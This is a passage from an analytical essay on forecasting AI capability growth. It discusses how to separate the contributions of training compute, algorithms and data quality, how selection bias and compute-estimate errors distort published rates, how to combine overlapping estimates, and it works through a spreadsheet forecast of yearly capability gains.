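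There is no neutral prior that would avoid this problem. A flat prior over every possible k and m fails because infinitely many pairs fit equally well and their probabilities can't add up to one. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general condition that the prior for the unidentified parameter, given the identified one, must be proper. Ruling out negative effects solves this, but the forecaster still has to choose which quantity to spread probability evenly over, and choices that look neutral give different results. With compute growing fourfold, an even spread over compute's share of progress, from 0% to 100%, implies a 38% chance that software progress is above 10× a year. An even spread over the logarithm of software progress, from 1× to 100×, implies a 50% chance.

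A simulation should draw the values for compute and software as pairs. After unlimited data, the first forecaster knows that the total is 0.55, so a high value for compute must come with a low value for software. Drawing the two independently from the last row of the table would give the total a standard deviation of 0.13 instead of zero.

### Better data or better use of data

The same problem appears in a stricter form inside software progress. In the augmented scaling law, effective data is D × e^(g_D × t). Suppose that the quality of text improves at a rate q and that algorithms get better at learning from any given text at a rate u. Then

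D × e^(q × t) × e^(u × t) = D × e^((q + u) × t)

The law contains only the sum of two rates: how fast text improved and how fast algorithms got better at using it. The central estimate of that sum, g_D, was about 0.90 a year. Text could have improved at 0.90 a year while algorithms got no better at using it, or the reverse, or anything in between. All of these splits predict the same loss for any given model.

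A model with an unusual compute budget for its date would help separate the contributions of compute and software. But no collection of model sizes, token counts, dates and losses can separate q from u, because they never appear separately. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues list this among their limitations, and say that their measured savings in compute include improvements in data quality. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as a record of which dataset each model was trained on, or an experiment that trains old and new algorithms on the same text. The prior for data progress therefore has to come from outside the trend.

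### Laboratories choose their own compute

A regression can estimate k only because models scatter around the compute trend. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this scatter can be misleading, because laboratories don't choose their training runs at random.

The augmented scaling law assumes that efficiency depends only on the date. Taken literally, this means that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year, so Anthropic could not be ahead of xAI or a university. Whitfill finds that hard to believe and adds a hidden term, ε, for how much better or worse a laboratory's algorithms are than the average at the time.

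There is good evidence that such differences are large. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. They compared models from the same developer, adjusting for compute and release period, and found that the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as the model at the 10th.

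Whitfill next assumes that laboratories learn how good their algorithms are, for instance from small experiments, before they decide how much compute and data to use. If so, ε will usually be correlated with the size of the run. The analyst can't see ε, so the regression attributes some of its effect to compute or data.

To find the direction of the error, Whitfill simplifies the law by treating the model as infinitely large and the irreducible loss as zero. With p for the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the loss is then

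ln L = ln B − β × (ln D + p × t + ε)

The analyst fits the same equation without ε. Whitfill proves that the estimate of p will be too low if laboratories with better algorithms use more data, and too high if they use less. The size of the error, in a very large sample, is

bias = −(p + c_D) × Cov / (V + Cov)

c_D is the yearly growth rate of dataset size, Cov is the covariance between ln D and ε, and V is the variance of ln D around its time trend. The proof assumes that datasets have grown, that more data helps and that algorithms have improved, which are all mild assumptions. It also assumes that Cov, if negative, is smaller in size than V.

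V is in the denominator, so a given covariance causes more bias when datasets stick more closely to their trend. Collecting data on more models would reduce the random error from closely linked drivers, but it would not reduce this bias.

Whitfill then ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The true rate of progress in these simulations was 0.45 a year on a logarithmic scale, which Whitfill calls 45%. With a correlation of 0.5 between ε and dataset size, the regression's estimate was 16.5%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it was 93%. Whitfill had to assume how much laboratories differ, which affects these figures, and warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

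Nobody knows whether the correlation between algorithm quality and scale is positive or negative. It would be positive if companies with strong engineering teams have both the largest datasets and the best algorithms. But a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a bigger training run, which would make the correlation negative. The efficiency differences that Mertens and colleagues measured can't settle this because they are regression residuals, which least squares makes uncorrelated with compute even when the true hidden quality is correlated with it.

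Whitfill offers some evidence that selection may have lowered the historical estimate of β. In controlled experiments, where selection is impossible because the algorithm stays fixed, β is about 0.37. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from historical data. Since the rate of progress is the time effect divided by β, a β nine times too small would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

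The ninefold figure is inconsistent with Whitfill's own algebra. Selection changes how the regression divides the time trend between data growth and algorithms, but the total, β × (p + c_D), stays the same. Suppose that dataset size grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate mentioned earlier for the largest datasets, so that c_D is 0.88. The estimates of 0.04 for β and 0.90 for p give a total of 0.071. If the true β were 0.37, p + c_D would be only 0.19, and p would have to be about −0.7, meaning that algorithms got much worse every year. In this simplified model, β can't be above about 0.08 unless algorithmic progress was negative, so selection can explain only a small part of the gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

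The original estimate could still be far too high, though. If the true β were 0.06, p would be about 0.3 instead of 0.9, so a fairly modest selection effect could produce a threefold overstatement. Whitfill is still right that the problem affects nearly every estimate from historical data, even though the most striking number doesn't hold up. Solving the problem requires evidence in which something other than the quality of a laboratory's algorithms determines its compute, and experiments are the clearest case.

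### Dividing the credit

Suppose experiments have established these effects. Starting from some old model, more compute alone would raise a capability score by 10 points, better algorithms alone by 2, and both together by 20. How much of the 20-point gain did compute contribute?

If compute comes first, it adds 10 and algorithms then add the other 10. If algorithms come first, they add 2 and compute then adds 18. Both accounts are correct. Shapley values, which come from game theory, take the average:

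| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10 | 10 |
| Algorithms first | 18 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 14 | 6 |

Each driver gets credit for what it would have added alone plus half of the 8 points that appear only when both are present. The credits always add up to the total and don't depend on the order in which the drivers are added. But splitting those 8 points equally is a convention that no measurement could show to be right or wrong.

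Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the paper version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of image-recognition models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later did the same for language models. The shares vary widely with the pair:

| Comparison | Scaling of models, compute and data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
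| Images: AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 29% | 71% |
| Images: AlexNet to ViT-e | 58% | 42% |
| Images: ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 75% | 25% |
| Text: 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 59% | 41% |
| Text: 2012 recurrent network to Gopher (2021) | 78% | 22% |
| Text: 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Epoch AI summarises the image results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. For language models, the share for algorithms also includes better data. All these results are for models that are now several years old. The rows differ mostly because of what changed between the two models being compared. GPT-2 was largely a bigger Transformer trained on more text, so nearly all of the improvement is attributed to scaling.

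The identification problem also affects the shares. Erdil and Besiroglu had so little information about the effect of dataset size that, without priors, about 5% of their resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for it. They added priors centred on zero and chose the widths that gave the best predictions for models left out of the fit. This was a sensible fix, but the share attributed to data now depends partly on the prior.

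The performance level that the analyst chooses can also change the estimated contribution of each driver. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.7 months. Early networks might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all of the progress at that level.

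Even a single regression can support several shares. Mertens and colleagues related scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to training compute, release period and developer. They left out reasoning models. Their results answer three different questions about compute:

| Question | Compute's share |
|---|---|
| How much of the variation among all 809 models does it explain? | 32% |
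| How much of GPT-4.5's score does it account for? | 88% |
| How much of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 does it account for? | About 116% |

The first share is low because models differ for many reasons, including what their developers tuned them to do. The last is above 100% because Llama 2 70B did better than its compute, developer and release date would predict, while GPT-4.5 did somewhat worse. On a log-odds scale, compute added 2.9, other industry-wide and company-specific improvements added 1.0, and these model-specific differences subtracted 1.3, for a total gain of about 2.5.

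The 2.9 is uncertain. It comes from multiplying an estimated 5,000-fold increase in compute (3.7 factors of ten) by a slope of 0.79 per factor of ten. Among large models from major developers, the slope was only 0.47, which would reduce compute's contribution to 1.7, or about 70% of the gain. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, and if it were ten times too high, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 with the steeper slope. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that source, and scaling was still the main cause of progress at the frontier.

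### Why past credit is not a forecasting weight

A driver's Shapley share does not show how much progress would be lost without growth in that driver. In the worked case, compute's share is 70%, or 14 of the 20 points of progress. Subtracting that share leaves 6 points, but without growth in compute the score would rise by only 2, because the gains that needed both drivers would disappear as well. Algorithms' share is 6 points, but without better algorithms the score would rise by 10 points, not 14.

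Each driver's share of progress does work as a weight in the simple equation at the start of this section, where the effects add up without interacting. If compute supplies 42% of yearly progress, halving the growth rate of ln(compute) reduces that progress by 21%. This calculation is valid only if k is known, the equation still holds under the new conditions, and m doesn't change when compute growth does.

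The last requirement is the most doubtful. Most estimates measure algorithmic progress per year, but Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of its regularity may come from the steady growth of compute. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In either case, a Shapley analysis credits algorithms with some gains that would shrink if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues include this dependence in their forecast of time horizons. Under OpenAI's projected compute, they forecast that AI agents will reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. A forecast that slowed only compute's share of past progress, and let software continue as before, would show a much shorter delay.

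*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally, but only while there is enough training compute to use them. As long as compute stays ahead, the capability record looks the same as if compute and algorithms simply multiplied, and each appears to have contributed the same share of past progress. If compute then stopped at a level T, capability would eventually stall at T², however good the algorithms became, whereas under simple multiplication it would keep rising. The paper also suggests that past dependence on compute might exaggerate the risk of a stall, because researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs in the expectation that runs would keep getting larger. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for different algorithms.

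## Evidence that separates the drivers, and how much weight to give it

To learn what one driver contributes, researchers need cases where it changes while the others stay fixed, or the reverse. Ablation experiments, which change one part of a training recipe at a time, provide the cleanest evidence, but the published ones are far smaller than frontier runs. Researchers can instead compare released models that happen to match in recipe, training compute, pretraining loss or capability.

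### Models that share a recipe

Developers often release a model in several sizes, all trained with the same code and the same kind of data. Software is then the same throughout the family, so differences in capability come from compute. Ho and colleagues use such families in two steps. First, they fit a line to each family,

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

and average the slopes to get a single k. Then they subtract k × ln(compute) from the capability of every other model. The remainder, b, is a measure of the model's software. If b rises by Δb a year among frontier models, software progress is e^(Δb/k).

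Three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each:

| Family | k | Yearly gain at fixed compute (Δb) | Software progress (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (1 family; 2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

With the average k of 0.168, Δb is 0.297 and e^(0.297/0.168) is 5.9, which gives the central estimate of about 6× a year. The range across the families is 1× to 50×, mostly because of k, which enters the calculation twice. A lower k increases both the share of the trend attributed to software and the amount of compute equivalent to a given gain in capability.

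Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result than of the other two, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. Tracking the models with the best software (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. Putting distilled models back in the data adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15, and gives an estimate of about 5×.

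The method avoids the worst problem with historical regressions, because a laboratory's hidden skill can't distort k when every model in the family comes from the same laboratory. But it uses twelve Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute across the whole industry. The families are also not ideal for this, because Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same 2 trillion tokens. The smallest model was therefore far from the best split between parameters and text, while the largest was close to it. By the refitted Chinchilla law, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.100. The same tenfold increase in compute would lower it by only 0.075 for a developer who chose the best split at both budgets.

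If capability behaves like loss in this respect, a k from such a family is about a third too high. Correcting for this would lower the average k from 0.168 to 0.125. With compute growing fourfold a year and capability rising 0.55 units, the estimate of software progress would then roughly triple, from between 6× and 7× to about 20×.

### The same compute, years apart

Comparing an old model with a new one that used the same training compute shows directly that software has improved. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025 and that used about the same training compute but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI then estimates how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match that score, based on how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. This implies that the compute needed for a given score fell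 by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which compounds to a factor of 32 to 3,125 over five years. Converting the difference in scores into compute therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty, even when the two models' training compute matches perfectly.

The conversion probably gives too low a figure. OpenAI's later models had better software as well as more compute, so the rise in their scores overstates how much compute alone would have raised GPT-3's score. Other errors push the figure up. The newer model reasons before it answers, which takes extra compute with each use, and it may have learned partly from a stronger model, whose training compute the comparison leaves out.

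Ho and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with many models, sorting them into 19 narrow bands of training compute and following the best capability score in each band over time. These scores rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. At a k of 0.168, a gain of 0.4 is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 11 each year. The bands overlap, some contain only three models, and Ho and colleagues trust this method less than their two-step one.

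### The same pretraining loss

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, holds pretraining loss fixed instead. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the underlying pretrained models on text written after their training data ended, then fitted a linear equation that predicts the ECI score from log-perplexity and release date (R² = 0.90). At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the frontier of open models rose over the same period (interval 35% to 75%). The results changed little when perplexity was measured on code, web text or other material.

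The comparison divides progress into the part that comes from lower pretraining loss (48%) and the part that comes after pretraining (52%), so the 52% is not software's share. More compute, better algorithms and better data all lower pretraining loss, so the 48% contains contributions from all three drivers. The 52% includes gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, both of which also use compute. If reinforcement learning took negligible compute, training compute's share of progress among open models would be at most 48%, which is compatible with the 42% implied by a k of 0.168 and fourfold growth in compute.

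Perplexity and release date are also correlated, so a sample of 19 models can't separate their effects very precisely. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that the figure applies to closed models. Open models may gain more after pretraining because their developers can train them on the output of stronger closed ones. The lower end of the interval is the most useful part of the result for a forecaster, because even 35% would be too much to leave out by forecasting from pretraining loss alone.

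### Catching up and moving ahead

The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress come from measuring how much compute it takes to reach a capability that some model already has. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each of several score levels, Scher found the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line fitted through those models gives the yearly fall in required compute.

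The median across the levels was 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. That average depends heavily on one level, a score of 45, for which compute appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year based on six models released within seven months. Without that level, the average would be about 25×. The median barely depends on it, so 16× is the better summary of the data.

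In the online discussion, a critic blamed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44× and the same median. The critic accepted that these models weren't the main cause, but still thought the method was too sensitive to small choices. Their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were fairly similar, with Scher expecting the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall 20-fold and the critic expecting about 13-fold.

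A follower has advantages that the laboratory at the frontier lacks. It can train on text written by the leading model (distillation), copy published methods, and spend money with more confidence because someone has already shown that the goal is reachable. But Scher also suggests that software might matter more at the frontier, because compute may bring sharply diminishing returns there, so that further progress without better algorithms would take enormous budgets. The catch-up rate is therefore not a strict upper limit on frontier software progress, though it is probably higher because of distillation.

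A comparison of two models from one company provides some evidence. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. This implies that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell by at least 40× a year. But Scher chose the pair partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency at release, and the newer one reasons at length before answering. Taking the other literature into account, Scher estimates 20× a year for catching up to existing capabilities, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

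### When the compute figures are wrong

All of these comparisons except the one at fixed loss require knowing how much compute went into each model, which developers of closed models mostly keep secret. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities and that outside estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same points that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

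The word "most" allows for some larger models. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov thinks the biggest, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models. After the announcement, he worked through what a quarter of that figure would imply about their size and how Anthropic trained them.

An overestimate of that size can bias an estimate of software progress in either direction. Suppose a closed model took 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP but outsiders believe it took 3 × 10^26, and an open model then matches it a year later with 1.5 × 10^25. The required compute appears to have fallen 20× when it fell only 5×, because the comparison starts from the inflated figure.

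At the frontier, the same mistake makes software progress look slower. With a k of 0.168, a yearly gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a 26-fold increase in effective compute. If analysts think training compute grew fourfold a year, they attribute the remaining 6.6× to software. But if their compute figures were right two years ago and are four times too high today, compute grew only twofold a year and software progress was 13× a year.

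| Comparison | Software progress with inflated compute | With correct compute |
|---|---|---|
| Open model catches up with closed model | 20× | 5× |
| Frontier models over two years | 6.6× | 13× |

If outsiders had overestimated every model by the same factor, correcting the estimates wouldn't change the growth rates. How much the growth rates change therefore depends on when the overestimates began, which Anthropic's statement does not settle.

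Random errors matter as well, even when they average out to zero. In a regression on compute and date, noise in the compute figures flattens the estimated k by the factor

V / (V + V_error)

where V is the true variance of ln(compute) around its trend and V_error is the variance of the errors. Suppose models typically scatter around the trend by a factor of 4.5 (a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale) and the estimates are typically off by a factor of 2. The estimated k is then 18% too low. A true k of 0.168 comes out as 0.138, and software progress of 6.6× comes out as 13×. Scher's method has a related weakness, because it selects the models that seem to have used the least compute, and some of them seem that way only because of an error. An early version of the analysis gave about 200×, until Scher found and corrected faulty compute figures for a couple of small models.

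Kaplan knows Anthropic's internal compute figures, so this part of the statement deserves a lot of weight. The claim that algorithms "dominated" is harder to use. If it means that software contributed more than half of the growth in effective compute, and compute grew 2.5× a year, then software progress was faster than 2.5× a year, but 3× and 30× would fit equally well. Kaplan may also be counting better data as algorithmic progress, as many papers do. McCandlish adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, its experience is a poor guide to the rest of the industry, where efficiency seems to vary greatly between developers.

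### How many independent estimates there are

In an Epoch AI essay from February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that software progress is 10× a year (2× to 50×). His guess covers all training compute, including compute used after pretraining. The published estimates he reviewed range from about 1.1× to 300×. Ho thinks the numbers rest on shoddy evidence, but he doubts it is a coincidence that several approaches are all consistent with gains of several times a year.

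Most of the estimates have the same weaknesses, though. Developers publish little about compute used after pretraining, so no study fully captures software progress at that stage. Studies that rely on benchmarks may overstate progress if developers train models to do well on the tests. Several studies, two of them led by Ho, also draw on Epoch AI's figures for training compute. The guess of 10× comes from reading the same literature, so a forecaster who averages it with the studies as if it were another measurement counts them twice.

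Estimates that agree support one another only if they measure the same thing and their errors are independent. The three similar rates listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* come from text prediction, a chief executive's guess and the prices of open models, so their agreement may not be strong evidence.

There is a simple formula for the value of overlapping evidence. If n estimates are equally precise and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

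n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With four estimates and a correlation of 0.6, n_eff is 4/2.8, or about 1.4. Adding more studies of the same kind doesn't help much, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.7 here. A fifth study that uses different data and makes different assumptions would be worth far more than a hundred that don't.

Four central estimates in Ho's review are 3× from the 2024 study of language models, 3× from the study of compute slowdowns, 6× from the two-step method, and 16× from Scher's median. Their average on a logarithmic scale is 5.4×. Their published intervals imply that each has a standard error of roughly 0.9 on that scale, a factor of about 2.5. If we assume that standard error and independent errors, the 80% interval for the average runs from 3.1× to 9.7×. With a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, it runs from 2.1× to 14×. Nobody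 has measured this correlation, so using 0.6 is a judgement that 60% of the error variance comes from sources the studies share.

### Four ways to combine estimates

Precision weighting gives each estimate a weight of 1/s², where s is its standard error. It is the best method when the errors are independent and s includes every source of error, but neither condition holds here. Precision weighting would combine Ho and colleagues' two conflicting regressions, 20× a year (7× to 40×) and 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×), into 7.5×, with a 95% interval of about 4× to 14×. On a log scale, that interval is narrower than either of the originals, and it contains neither central estimate. It narrows because the method counts each regression as independent information and ignores how much they disagree.

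A hierarchical model allows for the disagreement. It assumes that each study measures its own quantity, θ_i, which differs from the rate of interest, μ, because of the study's data and methods:

θ_i ~ Normal(μ, τ²), estimate_i ~ Normal(θ_i, s_i²)

τ is the typical difference between studies, and the data help to estimate it. The weight on each study becomes 1/(s_i² + τ²), so a study with an unrealistically small s can no longer dominate. With the same two regressions, a rough calculation gives a τ of about 1.3 on the log scale and a 95% interval for μ of about 1× to 50×. Two studies can hardly determine τ, so its prior matters a lot.

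The model assumes that the studies' biases average out to zero. A mistake that they all make, such as using compute figures that are too high, would not average out. To account for this, the forecaster can add a shared bias with its own prior, which widens the interval for μ by an amount that more studies can't reduce. The forecaster can also add a separate term for estimates of catching up, so that Scher's result informs the estimate of the frontier rate without being treated as a direct measurement of it.

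Bayesian model averaging applies Bayes' rule, as in the example with 3× and 10×, to whole forecasting models rather than single estimates. It multiplies each model's prior probability by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model gave to the observed data, averaged over the model's prior for its parameters. It then weights each model's forecast by the resulting posterior probability. The method has the same flaw as the earlier example because it assumes that one of the listed models is true. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to whichever model is least wrong, even if a combination of models would predict better.

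Stacking drops that assumption. It looks for the combination of forecasts that would have predicted best on data that the models hadn't seen. If p_j(y_i) is the probability density that model j gave to outcome y_i before seeing it, stacking chooses weights w_j that add up to one and maximise

Σ_i ln( Σ_j w_j × p_j(y_i) )

Suppose two models have each forecast the capability scores of ten new releases. Model A gave a density of 0.20 to seven of the scores and 0.02 to the other three. Model B gave 0.05 to the seven and 0.15 to the three. A's joint density for the ten scores is 39 times B's, so averaging with equal priors puts 97% of the weight on A. Stacking puts 71% on A and 29% on B, and that mixture would have given the ten scores about three times the joint density of the averaged forecast. If another ten releases followed the same pattern, averaging would favour A by 1,500 to 1, while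 the stacking weights would stay the same.

| Method | What it assumes | Where it fits this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Precision weighting | Independent errors, fully described by the standard errors | Repeated runs of one experiment |
| Hierarchical model | Studies differ around a common rate | Combining published rates of software progress |
| Bayesian model averaging | One of the listed models is true | Choosing among models when the list is probably complete |
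| Stacking | Past predictive performance carries over | Combining forecasts when every model is wrong |

Every model of AI progress is wrong in some way, so stacking is the best choice for combining their forecasts of capability. Each model should be tested on releases later than the ones it was fitted to, since forecasters also have to predict later releases. With only a dozen or so independent releases, the weights will be noisy, so it is sensible to pull them part of the way towards equal weights.

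Stacking can't determine how fast software improves, however, because models that divide the same trend differently among compute, algorithms and data can predict past releases equally well. To estimate that rate, the forecaster still needs the within-family and matched comparisons, combined in a hierarchical model.

### Priors for the three drivers

The best current figures for training compute describe the supply of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. But developers can change the share of their chips they use for one training run, so compute per run can grow faster or slower than the stock. In a review, Ho observes that capabilities rose over the preceding year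 without much growth in training compute.

The sizes of individual runs suggest a similar or slower pace. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023. If the leading models of mid-2026 used between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, compute grew 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, due to begin in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27, which would be a big jump. A median of 2.5× a year therefore seems reasonable, with the fourfold growth in the earlier examples near the top of the range.

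Slower compute growth leaves more of the capability trend for software to explain. With a k of 0.168 and compute growing 2.5-fold, a gain of 0.55 units a year implies software progress of about 11×. The comparison with GPT-3 and the ablation experiments point to lower rates, and the catch-up estimates to higher ones. These priors for the next few years put the total a little below Ho's guess of 10×:

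| Quantity | Median | 80% interval | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest runs | 2.5× a year | 1.5× to 4× | Chip supply, sizes of known runs |
| Algorithms, at fixed compute and data | 5× a year | 1.7× to 15× | Family and matched comparisons, less data's share |
| Data quality, at fixed compute | 1.5× a year | 1.1× to 3× | The range of estimates for better data |
| Total software progress | about 8× a year | 2.5× to 28× | Product of the two rows above |
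| Return to compute, k | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.21 | Llama and Qwen families |

The prior medians imply a capability gain of 0.16 × ln(2.5 × 8), or 0.48 units a year. The observed trend is 0.55, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so the priors are consistent with it but slightly low. A simulation should sample k jointly with software progress, and the gain from data jointly with compute growth.

These priors rely partly on estimates that Ho and colleagues derived from the capability trend up to late 2025. A forecaster who updates them on the whole trend would therefore count the same scores twice and get an interval that is too narrow. Updating only on models released in 2026 avoids most of this problem.

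## A worked forecast from start to finish

A small spreadsheet model is enough to turn beliefs about the drivers into a forecast. For illustration, this one uses 2025 figures, with frontier capability rising 0.55 units a year and training compute growing 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives newer figures of 14 index points a year, or about 0.59 units, and fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2020. Compute growth since GPT-4 looks slower, at only threefold a year, based on the increase from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which Our World in Data reports as the highest estimate for any notable model.

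### One trend, three splits

The model starts from the equation used earlier for the identification problem:

yearly gain = k × ln(G) + m

G is the yearly growth factor of training compute, k is the return to compute, and m is the yearly gain from software at fixed compute. The trend fixes the total at 0.55, and ln(4.5) is 1.504, so m has to be 0.55 − 1.504 × k. The implied software progress is e^(m/k). The values of k are the lowest, average and highest from the Llama families:

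| k | Gain from compute | Gain from software (m) | Software progress | Forecast if both trends continue | Forecast if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22× | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6× | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5× | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Forecasters whose estimates of software progress differ by a factor of six make the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing 4.5-fold. If compute stops growing, the highest forecast is about 1.5 times the lowest. Forecasters therefore need to separate compute from software to estimate the effect of a chip shortage, but not if they are confident that the trends will continue. The range in the last column is probably still too narrow, since Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at fixed compute between about 0.1 and 0.5 units.

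### Adding interaction

The table assumes that software keeps improving at its old pace after compute stops. It might not, because researchers need compute for experiments and because some innovations help only in larger runs, the possibility that Davidson examined. Let φ be the share of software progress that needs growing compute. The equation becomes

yearly gain = k × ln(G) + m × (1 − φ + φ × ln(G)/1.504)

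When compute grows 4.5-fold, the bracket equals 1 and φ has no effect, so, as with k, we can't estimate φ from the past trend. When compute stops growing, ln(G) is 0 and the bracket equals 1 − φ. If half of software progress needs growing compute (φ = 0.5), the forecasts for that case fall by half, to 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12.

A complete stop is an extreme case. The next table uses k = 0.168 and includes a slowdown to 2.5-fold growth, the rate at which new chip capacity has been growing:

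| Yearly growth in compute | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2.5× | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

The last column would be the same for any k. If all software progress depends on growing compute, software and compute slow down in proportion, and the forecast is 0.55 × ln(G)/1.504 regardless of how much each contributed to past progress. The split affects the forecast only because software might keep improving when compute growth slows.

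### Adding data

Some of the software gain comes from better data, and that part could fade as developers run out of easy improvements. Suppose data accounts for a fifth of the total, roughly what the earlier priors imply (1.5× a year from data, within software progress of 8×). Suppose also that data provides its full gain in the first year, half as much in the second and a quarter in the third. This step covers only data quality, because the model already counts extra tokens as compute.

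Over three years, the capability gains are:

| | k = 0.12 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Compute keeps growing, data gains fade | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Compute stops, φ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Compute stops, φ = 0.5, data gains fade | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

When data gains fade, the three values of k give slightly different forecasts even while compute keeps growing, because one part of software progress no longer follows its trend. The difference is about 5% of the three-year gain, but it would be much larger for a forecaster who thinks data supplies most of software progress.

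### Weights, and a mean that describes nothing

To get a single forecast, the forecaster needs to assign probabilities. The three values of k could get 25%, 50% and 25%. Compute continuing to grow 4.5-fold could get 60%, and that growth stopping could get 40%.

There are good reasons to doubt that compute will keep growing at this pace. Bigger investments take longer to turn into chips. Epoch AI estimates two to three years for a data centre and power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion, and four to five years for a new chip factory. The length of training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense. Without longer runs, compute growth would fall from 4.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year unless developers used more chips to compensate. The leading laboratories have also been growing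 faster than the world's supply of chips, and Epoch AI points out that they can't do so for long once they hold a large share of it. These constraints suggest a slowdown more than a stop, but the example uses a stop to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Outcome | Probability | Yearly gain, φ = 0 | Yearly gain, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 60% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Compute stops, k = 0.12 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.18 |
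| Compute stops, k = 0.168 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Compute stops, k = 0.20 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Weighted mean | | 0.45 | 0.39 |

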